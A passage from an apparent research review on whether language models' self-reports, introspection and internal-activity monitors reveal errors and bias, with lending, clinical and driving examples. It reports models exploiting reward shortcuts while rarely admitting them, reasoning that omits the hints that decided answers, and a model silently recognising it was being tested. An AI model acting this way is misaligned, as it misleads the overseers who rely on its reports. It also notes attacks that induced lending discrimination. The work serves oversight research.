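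Accuracy alone can make such predictions look much better than they are. If edits change a model's answer 5% of the time, a model that always predicts no change will be right 95% of the time. Zeng and colleagues therefore score each model by how far it beats a simple rule like this. A lender should do the same. If one loan denial in 20 is due to the applicant's neighbourhood, a model that always reports that the neighbourhood had no influence is 95% accurate but never identifies a biased denial.

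Training raised the overall score in three families of open models. Zeng and colleagues also ran preliminary studies of whether self-reports are useful in practice, including one for auditors who probe a model for weaknesses. The reports provided some useful leads, but the effects were small and varied with the setting. The researchers advise checking a report against tests before acting on it, because an unreliable one "can be worse than no self-report at all". A report that helps an auditor understand why a model refused a harmful request could also help an attacker get around the refusal.

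#### Training models to confess

OpenAI has tried to reward honest self-reports directly. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), its researchers trained GPT-5 Thinking to follow an answer with a confession, a separate statement about whether the answer complied with the model's instructions. During training, the reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and admitting a fault didn't reduce the reward for the answer. The idea is that when admitting a fault carries no penalty, telling the truth is easier for the model than maintaining a lie.

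Training made the confessions modestly more honest. Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model both broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This result is encouraging for faults the model can recognise. For example, if a clinical assistant was told to check for drug interactions and skipped the check, it can compare its work with the instruction.

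Bias is harder to detect through a model's self-reports. A mortgage model that has learned to treat a majority-Black neighbourhood as a sign of credit risk may contain nothing that marks this as a fault. It could then deny wrongdoing without lying, so rewarding honesty wouldn't change its answer.

### Reports of internal states

Researchers can test whether a report depends on an internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the report changes too. Lindsey did this with a technique called concept injection. To find the pattern of internal activity that stood for "dust", for example, Lindsey asked a Claude model to talk about dust, recorded its activity just before it replied, and subtracted the average activity for other words.

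In a new conversation, Lindsey then told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asked whether it detected one. In some trials, Lindsey added the dust pattern to the model's activity as it answered. The text never mentioned dust, so the model couldn't have found the answer by reading.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then identified the thought correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, the commercial models raised no false alarms in 100 trials, though with that few trials the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

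Lindsey tested whether the injections simply made the model more likely to say yes by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often.

The failures matter more to anyone who wants to use such reports for monitoring. After one injection, of the concept "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had influenced what the model wrote without being reported. A clinical assistant that failed in this way would give a doctor advice influenced by a planted idea while reporting that it had detected nothing.

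The model also did much worse when it didn't know what to look for. Lindsey asked it only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. A hospital usually can't tell its assistant in advance what kind of disturbance to expect.

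In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called it an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's earlier activity, the model said the word was intentional. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, as introspection requires. This also means that anyone who can alter that state can get the model to say it intended words it didn't choose.

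#### What the model is detecting

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that injection gives the model information that isn't in the text, but they question what a "yes" from the model shows. In Lindsey's trials, the model's activity was unusual exactly when someone had altered it, so a model that could only detect that something was unusual would give the same answers as one that could detect tampering with its internal state.

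They separated the two possibilities by adding a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but nobody altered its internal activity. Two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, had reproduced the pattern that Lindsey found in Claude, but both also often reported the misleading prompts as injected thoughts.

Singh and colleagues then asked the models to choose whether a thought had been injected, a text had been manipulated or neither had happened. Llama performed close to chance and chose the injected thought too often, while Qwen was strongly biased toward answering that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. They claim that detecting injections isn't enough to prove introspection, but they don't conclude that models are incapable of it.

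*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* examines how an open model, Gemma3-27B, detects a concept injected into its activity. Some parts of the network respond to the disturbance and suppress other parts that would otherwise make the model say it detected no injection. Different mechanisms, mostly in later layers, identify the injected concept.

This circuit comes from the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, particularly the training on pairs of better and worse answers. Before this training, Gemma's output reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one.

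The circuit is good evidence that the model doesn't answer yes by accident. It doesn't settle the argument with Singh and colleagues, though, because a detector that responds to anything unusual would need a circuit too. They give the example of a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activity exceeds a threshold. Such a program could be very reliable without representing anything about the model's thoughts.

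Assistant training also seems to teach models to deny having internal states, which hides some of what they can detect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the part of Gemma's activity associated with refusals raised its rate of detecting injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. But the altered model was much better at detecting an injection than at naming the injected concept, and it did both correctly in only 24.1% of trials.

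*Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) reports a similar result for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model wrote that there had been no injection, even though its internal activity contained clear signs of one. Those signs faded in the last few layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection works in AI models raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and increased its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

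A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The choice of prompt can determine whether a monitor looks useless or promising, so a hospital would have to test the exact wording it planned to use. These findings also support reading the model's internal activity directly instead of relying on the model's description of it.

The most recent review, *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026), is sceptical. Shiller reran existing injection experiments on a wide range of models and tested explanations that don't involve introspection. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection. The most promising candidates are commercial models whose internals outsiders can't examine, so Shiller argues that developers should have to show that these models are different.

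A hospital that uses a different model can't infer much from Claude Opus 4.1's results, and even Opus 4.1 failed to detect about four in five of the concepts that researchers injected into its activations.

### Whether a model knows more than an outsider

Most of these experiments put something artificial into the model. A more practical test for privileged access compares how well the model and an outsider predict the model's behaviour.

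*LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* is an early paper that reports that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than another model with the same information about that behaviour. But the models struggled when the prediction depended on a long output, such as a story, and the training didn't carry over to related tasks.

Naphade and colleagues found that, without special training, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, on average across the tasks. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. In another test, GPT-5.2 had to predict, without reasoning first, which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning at length. Its predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were, which suggests that the model had some information about where its reasoning would lead.

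Zeng and colleagues didn't find that models have a consistent advantage in predicting their own behaviour. They trained models to predict how often an edit would change an answer, then paired them and had each predict its own behaviour and the other's. A Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than Llama did. In a different pairing, Qwen and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B each did better at predicting its own behaviour.

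These results are compatible if models have a little information about themselves that outside predictors lack, but a more capable predictor can still be more accurate without it. Comparing self-reports with the average of other models' predictions is then too easy a test. A bank can choose the best outside predictor it can find, so self-reports should have to be more accurate than that predictor.

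The outsider can be very simple. In one type of experiment, researchers measure a feature of a model's internal activity as it reads each sentence, then label the sentence high or low based on the measurement. They show the model some labelled sentences and ask it to label new ones. Since the labels come from the model's own activity, labelling the new sentences correctly looks like introspection.

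Singh and colleagues trained small classifiers on the same task, giving them only the numbers that represent the input words before the model has processed them. These classifiers matched or beat the model because the internal measurements largely followed the meaning of the sentences, which anyone can read. When the researchers used a measurement that no longer followed the meaning, Llama did hardly better than it would have by always picking the most common label.

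They found the same problem in an experiment on conflicting beliefs, in which a model that knows Paris is the capital of France reads evidence that the capital is Rome. The model has to predict which of three levels describes the strength of a belief inside it. Gemma 3-27B correctly predicted the strength of its original belief 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only the names "France" and "Rome", and not the misleading evidence or anything inside Gemma, was right 57% of the time.

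In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues propose a definition under which a model introspects only if it gets information about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. They tested whether models could work out their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The models could appear to introspect under a looser definition but did not meet this one.

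In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict whether they would answer factual multiple-choice questions correctly. On questions similar to the training data, the models' stated confidence followed their real accuracy. In other subject areas, it instead followed how strongly they favoured one answer.

An outsider can measure a model's consistency by asking it the same question ten times and counting how often each answer appears. Asking the model once for its confidence takes less computation, so its answer could still be useful. But neither method catches a model that gives the same wrong diagnosis every time. Yax and colleagues therefore doubt that this kind of training teaches models to recognise their confident errors in general.

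### Reports of reasons

The best-known test of whether models state their real reasons is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

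When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers knew the hint had made a difference because they also had the model's answers without it. Someone who read only the reasoning would usually have found an argument for the answer and no mention of the hint. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

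Researchers trained models in settings where a shortcut earned a high score without solving the task. The models learned to use the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of these settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. This should worry a lender that trains a model on its past decisions, since the model may learn to use an applicant's neighbourhood as a shortcut and never mention it.

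A hint that simply gives the answer is especially easy to leave out of a chain of thought, because the model can use it without any working. Information that takes many written steps to use is more likely to appear in those steps. A chain of thought should therefore be better at exposing a long, faulty calculation of a borrower's income than a quick association between a postcode and risk. Many of the biases that lenders and hospitals worry about are probably quick associations.

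Newer models still leave out important information. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to recognise the effect of the misleading statement in the maths problem, although that test asked for a prediction, not an explanation of an answer already given. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. The paper found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this, and other methods supported this reading.

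That omission could make an audit misleading. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, it will look safer in a bank's trial run than it is, and its written reasoning may not show that it detected the test.

Hint tests use influences that researchers planted, so they can show that a model can leave a decisive factor out of its explanation, but not how often its reasons are wrong in ordinary work. Researchers have run similar tests on medical questions, where a wrong suggestion from a colleague or an earlier note is a realistic hint.

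### What a bank or hospital needs from a self-report

A loan officer doesn't need to know whether a model has a representation of its own thoughts or merely reacts to something odd, as long as it flags bad decisions. Even the confusion that Singh and colleagues found might be useful. Someone is unlikely to inject patterns into a hospital assistant's activity, but could well plant a misleading instruction in a patient's record. A monitor that can't tell injected patterns from planted instructions could still send the output to a doctor.

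A model's self-reports should be compared with monitoring from outside the model. If an inexpensive program that reads only the model's inputs and outputs catches the same failures with no more false alarms, the self-reports add nothing. For example, an instruction planted in the model's input is text, so a filter might find it before the model reports it.

Suppose a lender reviews 1,000 loan denials, in 50 of which the applicant's neighbourhood was the deciding factor, and asks the model about each one. The model reports the neighbourhood's influence in 30 of those 50 cases and wrongly reports it in 95 of the other 950. A miss rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10% would be far better than would be expected from the hint tests, and might seem worthwhile.

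Now suppose a simple program flags borderline applicants from areas with large minority populations. Like the model, it catches 30 of the 50, with the same number of false alarms. If both catch the same 30, the lender has no use for the model's answers. If the model catches 12 that the program missed, the two together catch 42, though they may also produce more false alarms.

Rerunning each application with a different neighbourhood would serve the lender better than either option. It takes about as much computing as asking the model a question, and it measures the neighbourhood's influence directly instead of relying on the model's account of it. However, a rerun tests only the factors the lender changes, and the lender may not think of every factor that could matter. Self-reports could help by suggesting which factors to vary, which is close to the modest role that Zeng and colleagues found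 for them.

A hospital has no similarly quick way to detect an ordinary misdiagnosis. Rerunning the case can show that the patient's sex or a colleague's suggestion changed the model's answer, but it can't show that the answer is wrong, because the hospital doesn't yet know the right one. The model's self-report could be more useful here, but the hospital would have to test whether it identifies real errors, including those the model made confidently, and compare the results with those of a doctor or another model reading the same record.

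## Whether internal signals reveal failures that outputs do not

An internal-state monitor doesn't depend on the model's answers about itself. For everyday use, though, it is worth building only if ordinary mistakes leave a trace in the model's activity that adds information beyond the inputs and outputs.

### Building a monitor

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, describe a recent monitor for object detectors, the networks that draw boxes around vehicles and people in a car's camera images. Engineers follow much the same steps for a language model:

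1. Record the activity. Keser and Knoll froze each detector so that it could not change any further, ran it on driving images and saved numbers from four stages of its network.
2. Label the failures. They compared the detector's boxes with boxes that people had drawn. An image counted as a failure if the detector missed even one vehicle or person.
3. Train a small classifier to recognise the activity that accompanies failures. It should learn from images that the detector did not train on, because a network makes unusually few mistakes on its own training data.
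4. Set a threshold. The classifier gives each new image a score, and engineers choose the score at which the car slows down or asks the driver to take over.

The classifier can be very simple. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, trained one to predict false answers from four language models that were answering medical questions. It multiplies each internal number *h* by a learned weight *w*, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

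P(false answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))

This classifier reads the model's internal activity at the end of the question, before the model begins to answer. Its AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.86 across the four models. Using 500 internal values picked at random worked about as well as using the best selection, so the signal was spread widely. But when Vankadaru and colleagues altered the activity associated with false answers, the answers did not reliably become true. A hospital could use such a monitor to flag a diagnosis that may be wrong, but not to correct it.

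A novelty detector doesn't need labels, which usually take the most work because somebody has to find out which outputs were wrong. It learns what a model's activity normally looks like and flags anything unfamiliar. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) built several of these detectors in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. They compressed the activity into 128 numbers, fitted a statistical model of how those numbers vary across the training drives, and gave high scores to activity that was improbable under the statistical model.

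However, unfamiliar internal activity often has little to do with failure. For LaneSegNet, which maps the lanes around a car, the better novelty detector reached an AUROC of 0.729, while a classifier trained on failure labels reached 0.773 with the same internal features. For VAD, which plans the car's path, two novelty detectors scored 0.500 and 0.526, about as good as guessing. VAD apparently makes many of its mistakes in scenes that produce familiar internal activity. A novelty detector might still catch a new kind of failure that was missing from a classifier's training data, but it is a poor substitute for a classifier trained on labels when the kind of failure is common.

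### Missed objects

Keser and Knoll compared their internal monitor with one that read only the detector's confidence scores. The internal monitor was clearly better for the Faster R-CNN detector on KITTI, a set of urban driving images, with an AUROC of 0.842 against 0.735. On BDD100K, a larger and more varied set, its lead was smaller, at 0.716 against 0.701.

On BDD100K, the internal monitor missed only 3.1% of the images in which Faster R-CNN had overlooked something, while the confidence monitor missed 16.5%. But the internal monitor's AUROC was only 0.716, so it could miss so few failures only by flagging many good images. Together, its miss rate and AUROC imply a false alarm rate of at least 26%, and probably more than 50%, so a car that slowed down at every alarm would often do so needlessly.

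The choice of threshold can also change which monitor performs better. With another detector, DETR, the new monitor had the highest AUROC on KITTI but missed 21% of failures at the chosen threshold, while an older monitor that uses only the last stage of the network missed 6%. A carmaker that chose between them by AUROC could pick the one that misses more than three times as many failures, unless it also changed the threshold.

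Some of the false alarms were really mistakes in the labels. In one image, the detector had correctly found distant vehicles that the human annotators had left out. The monitor adds less than a millisecond per image.

Confidence scores are a fairly weak baseline, though, because a car has other information about when its cameras are likely to fail. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes a monitor that learns readable rules from conditions such as weather, road type, time of day and image contrast. One example is that the detector is reliable on a clear day on a city street with good contrast. On the driving data used in the paper, the monitor increased safety more than leading runtime monitors while keeping the car available to drive. It doesn't need access to the detector's internals, and engineers can keep training it when the detector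 changes. A monitor trained on internal activity may stop working after such a change, because the same internal values may no longer mean the same thing.

### The audit of driving monitors

Advani and colleagues tested whether a monitor needs access to a model's internals. They trained one monitor on the model's internal features, another on information available outside the model, and a third on both, then compared the three on the same unseen drives.

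LaneSegNet takes images from seven cameras and draws the nearby lanes as lines. For each image, the researchers matched the predicted lanes with the real ones and counted an average distance above half a metre as a failure. A monitor that used the model's internal features to detect these failures reached an AUROC of 0.780, while one that used only the finished map reached 0.825. The signals taken from the map included the model's confidence, the smoothness of the lines, whether a lane kept a steady width, and whether the model had drawn the same lane twice.

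VAD plans the car's path over the next three seconds. A failure meant that the planned path was, on average, more than two metres from the path the human driver took. The internal features reached 0.868, while the outside monitor reached 0.924 using only 24 numbers, which covered the planned path, the car's motion and the driving command, such as a turn.

The table gives the AUROC for these and three other kinds of failure. For VAD, "outputs" includes the car's motion and the driving command.

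| Failure | Internal features | Outputs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes off by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: path off by more than 2 m on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: more than 1 m to one side after three seconds | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| VAD: final direction wrong by more than 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| VAD: path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

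Adding internal features to the outputs gave no statistically clear gain in any of these cases. For LaneSegNet, the change in AUROC was −0.014, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.035 to +0.008. When the researchers repeated the training five times, the average change was +0.006, with an interval from −0.016 to +0.027. Combining the two monitors' finished scores instead of their inputs raised AUROC by 0.007, but this interval also included zero. A small benefit is still possible, but it would make little difference in practice. If the car rejected the riskiest fifth of LaneSegNet's maps, 32.86% of the remaining maps would be failures with the output monitor and 32.78% with the combined scores.

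The failure label depends on the planned path, which VAD's output monitor could see, so the comparison may have unfairly favoured it. Advani and colleagues therefore included failures that depend on information hidden from the monitor. For example, whether a path touches the road boundary depends on a map that the output monitor didn't have. The output monitor still did better than the internal features on boundary failures. For paths that came within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, the two were practically equal, at 0.703 and 0.705, and neither was very good.

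#### Predicting failure and adding information

A monitor can predict failures well without adding any information. VAD's final direction is wrong much more often in turns than on straight roads, so any monitor that can detect a turn will score well. The internal features reveal a turn, but so does the driving command, which reached an AUROC of 0.795 by itself. On sharply curved paths, where these failures are most common, every monitor performed close to chance. The internal features' AUROC of 0.910 therefore mostly reflects their ability to detect turns, rather than hidden weaknesses in the plan.

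The planned path can reveal failures better than the internal features from which the model computes it. In principle, those features contain whatever the path reveals, but a small classifier has to find the useful pattern among 512 internal numbers, with a limited number of failures to learn from. The path presents much of the same information in a form that is easier to use.

Whether an internal monitor looks successful can depend on the baseline. When Advani and colleagues counted both collisions and large deviations as failures, the monitor using internal features scored 0.844. That was higher than monitors using the driving command with either the planned path (0.815) or the car's motion (0.753), but lower than one using all the outside information together (0.900).

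This is strong evidence against assuming that internal access helps, but it covers only two models and fairly simple monitors. A more elaborate monitor might extract more from the internal signals. The planner test used recorded drives, so the car never followed VAD's path or had to recover from VAD's mistakes. The LaneSegNet test ignored lanes that the model missed altogether, which could be the more dangerous failure.

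### Hidden bias in lending models

A lender may look inside a model for a different reason, to check whether its internal activity is biased even when its decisions are fair. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for such bias in Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans.

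The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The decision differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. The test was large enough to rule out an average gap of more than about one percentage point on applications like these.

At every layer, Tripathy and Buckmann then subtracted the activity for the White name in each pair from the activity for the Black name, and averaged the result over all pairs. The average difference grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a size of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies and finally suppresses.

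I would be wary of making too much of the growth.

The difference began at layer 24 and peaked at layer 46, but at both layers it was about 1% of the size of the model's overall activity, so much of its growth seems to come from that overall activity increasing.

To test whether the signal could affect decisions, the researchers added it to the model's internal activity for 32 approved applications with White names. At layers 18 to 24, the strongest additions turned nearly all of these approvals into denials. The effect was much smaller when they pushed applications with Black names towards the White pattern or started from denials. This suggests that the model associates race with credit risk in a way that works mainly in one direction.

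But the strongest addition was 40 times the average difference between the names, far more than a real application would produce. The experiment shows that this information can affect the model's decision, but not that it ordinarily does.

As a placebo test, Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. The differences were smaller and flipped fewer decisions, so the main result probably isn't just due to changing a name. However, a smaller difference multiplied by the same number gives a weaker push, which could also explain why fewer decisions flipped. A comparison with pushes of equal size would be more convincing.

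The pattern also varied between models. Qwen2.5-14B made similarly even-handed decisions, but additions to its internal activity mainly flipped decisions on applications with Black names. Llama-3.1-8B's decisions were even-handed too, but adding to its activity produced incoherent output instead of reliable flips. A lender therefore can't assume that a hidden bias runs in the same direction in different models.

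#### Whether a hidden association is a fault

A number inside a model does not harm an applicant if it never affects a decision. Some internal differences are also unavoidable, because a model that reads two different names has to represent them differently. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should remove demographic information entirely, since it may have legitimate uses and removing it could make the model worse at other tasks.

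The association becomes a problem if a change in how the lender uses the model can make it affect decisions. In the same study, an automated search found instructions that did not explicitly ask for discrimination but lowered approvals for applicants with Black names. The gap was more than 20 percentage points in two of four runs, but less than 2 points in another. Retraining a tiny part of the model to discriminate also worked. These were deliberate attacks, but a lender might cause a similar change by accident when it rewrites the model's instructions or trains it on past decisions.

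A change in the application might also matter. Llama-3.1-8B treated names evenly here, yet Agarwal and colleagues found that it denied far more applicants from majority-Hispanic areas of New York than from matched majority-White areas. The two experiments differed in several ways, and nobody has shown that the same internal association explains both. Still, a model that passes a test with names can fail one with neighbourhoods.

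Tripathy and Buckmann recommend that auditors test a model's internal activity as well as its decisions. This could warn a lender that the model's fairness is fragile. But the strength of the hidden signal would help a lender choose between models only if it predicted which ones become biased after a change, and the study leaves that question to future work. Until then, a lender would learn more from rerunning paired applications after every change to the model or its instructions.

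#### Tracing and reducing a visible gap

Internal access may be more useful once a lender knows that its model is biased. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked five open models from 2024 to set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants. They ran each application twice, once describing the applicant as Black and once as white. When given full financial details, the models charged applicants described as Black between 5 and 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) more on average. Earlier research had found a gap of about 7 to 8 basis points in real lending.

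To trace where the models represented race, researchers compared activity on sentences that differed only in the words "Black" and "white". This gave them a pattern for race to look for at each layer. In Mistral v0.3, the pattern was strong in some very early layers when the model set an interest rate, but mainly in the last few when it approved or denied a loan. The researchers also replaced the applicant's race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, which has very few Black students. The pattern appeared strongly at the university's name.

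That is useful evidence that the model treats a university as a sign of race. It does not show where the bias arises, because a layer can represent race without using it to set the rate. Gemma's internal activity also differed by race, even though its decisions were nearly equal.

Cook and Kazinnik tested more directly whether the race pattern contributed to the gap by adding or subtracting some of it while the model worked. This reduced the average gap by about a third across models and by around 70% in the best cases. For Mistral with full financial details, the gap fell from 14 basis points to 3.9, but for the smaller Llama model it fell only from 6.5 to 6.1.

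A bank would face two problems in using this correction. The researchers appear to have chosen its strength using the same applicants on whom they measured the improvement, so it might work less well on new ones. They also applied it to only one racial group at a time, so a bank that copied the method would need to know each applicant's race and process applications differently because of it.

### Fabricated clinical statements

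The closest medical counterpart to the driving audit is a test in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026). The test paired each of 500 medical exam questions with its correct answer and with a wrong one, and asked four fairly small open models whether the answer was right. A simple classifier read each model's internal activity at the end of the question. Its AUROC ranged from 0.733 to 0.802 on questions in textbook style.

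The classifier was compared with three signals from the model's output. It easily beat a measure of how uncertain the model was about each word it wrote, and it beat a check of whether the model gave the same answer several times by 6 to 11 points of AUROC (hundredths on the scale from 0 to 1). But it had little or no advantage over the probability the model gave to the word "Yes" when asked if the answer was correct. The classifier led by 4 to 5 points on the two smaller models and practically tied on the two larger ones.

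Even the tie may overstate how well the classifier would work in a hospital. For the main comparison, Mishra and colleagues reported the layer that did best on the test questions, but a hospital would have to choose a layer before seeing the results. The "Yes" probability requires no training or failure labels, although a hospital can use it only if the provider reveals the model's word probabilities.

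The classifier held up reasonably well when the writing style changed, losing about 10 points on questions that looked like clinical notes or messages from patients. It lost only 3 points on medical specialties absent from its training. But on questions from an Indian medical entrance exam, it lost 21 points and did little better than guessing. Rewriting those questions in the style of the original exam didn't help. The most likely explanation is that the wrong answers were of a different kind. This is worrying because real errors in a hospital may differ from exam errors at least as much as the two exams' errors differ from each other.

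The scores were also badly calibrated, and for one model the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. Mishra and colleagues conclude that an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 isn't enough for safety monitoring that patients would depend on. Their test used wrong answers written for exams, not statements a model had made up.

#### Unsupported statements in summaries

Two other studies looked at summaries, where a statement is fabricated if the source doesn't support it. *From Attribution to Abstention* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) monitors summaries of doctor-patient conversations using attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next one. The monitor treats a sentence as well supported if it draws strongly on a particular part of the conversation, and flags it if the attention is spread thinly.

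This reached an AUROC of 0.77 with a model trained for medicine but only 0.59 with a general one. On the medical model, it did about as well as a confidence measure based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Withholding the least supported 20% of the medical model's sentences raised the share of accurate ones from 61.7% to 72.6%. Out of every 100 sentences, this removes about 16 inaccurate ones and 4 accurate ones but leaves about 22 inaccurate ones in the summary, so a doctor would still have to check everything.

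In *Reverse Probing*, Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026) tested discharge summaries in which medical experts had marked the unsupported facts. They gave each summary to a language model twice, once with the record of the hospital stay and once without it. If the record says the patient takes metoprolol, including the record should make the word "metoprolol" in the summary much easier to predict. If the record makes little difference, the word may be unsupported. A classifier combined these comparisons with features of the model's internal activity.

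Its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.94 in the main tests, while the best of eight adapted methods reached 0.72. However, the most consistent predictors came from the model's outputs, namely the change in its scores for possible next words when the record was included, and the probabilities of the neighbouring words. The result is therefore not good evidence that internal activity was needed.

Another reason not to count this as a success for self-monitoring is that the model reading the summaries had not written them. A hospital could use an open model this way to check text from a rented model whose internals it can't see. It would still get many false alarms, because only about 2% of the text in the AI-written summaries was unsupported. Average precision on those summaries was at most 29%.

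A hospital can also check a summary without any internal signals. *VeriFact* (2025) describes a system that compares each statement with the patient's record and labels it as supported, not supported or not addressed. The system uses a language model for the comparison, so it can make mistakes, but it can point the doctor to a particular statement and the evidence for or against it.

### When internal access earns its cost

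Internal features seem most likely to help when the output contains little information. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tested this on two small language models answering cybersecurity questions. Its output monitor was unusually thorough, combining the question, the text of the answer, the probabilities of the answer's words and the agreement between repeated answers.

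In one task, the models had to name a standard code for a type of attack or software weakness, and sometimes invented one. The output monitor reached an AUROC of 0.971 to 0.989, and internal activity added at most 0.004. When the models instead picked an answer from a list, the output monitor reached only 0.747 to 0.820, and internal activity added 0.029 for one model and 0.060 for the other. Part of the 0.060 gain arose because the output monitor used only the option the model chose. When Li and colleagues gave it everything the model had written, the gain fell to 0.039. That is still a real improvement, and a hospital assistant that outputs only a triage category might benefit similarly.

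Internal monitors may also give earlier warnings. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that simple measures of output confidence beat internal monitors for every model above 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. But the internal monitors could give a warning before the model had written anything. This helps a hospital little if it can hold the finished text for a few seconds to check it. An early warning could matter more in a car whose model takes a second or two to write a reason, if the warning is accurate enough to act on.

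Internal monitors can also save computing. Semantic entropy, a common output check, asks a model the same question several times and measures how much the meaning of its answers varies. An internal monitor may need only one run. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), neither approach scored consistently higher. On one dataset, semantic entropy scored 0.884 and an internal monitor 0.813 for one model, but for another model the internal monitor scored 0.888 and semantic entropy 0.844. A hospital that checks thousands of answers a day might reasonably accept a slightly weaker monitor that needs much less computing.

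Setting up and maintaining the monitor usually costs more than running it, though. Besides access to the model's internals, the hospital or lender needs labelled failures from its own cases, since a monitor trained on one medical exam did badly on another. It also has to retest the monitor, and perhaps retrain it, after each update to the model.

Before paying to monitor a model's internal signals, a hospital should build the best monitor it can from inputs and outputs, add the internal features, and compare the two versions on new cases at the same false alarm rate. If the internal features catch 5 additional dangerous errors per 1,000 cases, they may well be worth the expense in an emergency department. A higher AUROC for a monitor that uses only internal features wouldn't show whether adding them would catch any additional errors.

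## Whether stated reasons expose bias in lending

A lender that can't see inside its model can still read the reasons the model gives for its decisions. In the United States, lenders already have to give applicants reasons for a denial. If those reasons showed when a neighbourhood had affected a decision, lenders could monitor for bias using paperwork they already produce.

### What the law requires

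The duty to give reasons for a denial comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it. A denial notice must either contain the reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or missed a qualifying score. It doesn't have to explain how a factor hurt the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

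A lender that uses a scoring system must include in the denial notice every factor that was a principal reason for the denial, even one with no obvious connection to creditworthiness. If the system marked an applicant down mainly for their neighbourhood, the lender would have to say so in the notice, and the applicant could use it as evidence of discrimination.

These rules don't fit language models well. The commentary covers scoring systems, whose factors somebody can list, and human judgement, where the reasons must come from what the person reviewed. A language model processes the whole file, and nobody has a list of the factors it scored.

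Lenders must still give reasons for denying credit, but in May 2025 the CFPB withdrew its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which gave guidance on denial notices for decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists a 2023 circular on denial notices.

In April 2026, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) made a larger change by removing the "effects test", under which a neutral policy could count as discrimination because it harmed one group more. Neutral criteria now count as discrimination only if someone designed or applied them as proxies to intentionally favour or disfavour people for a protected characteristic. The rule did not change the regulation's section on reasons.

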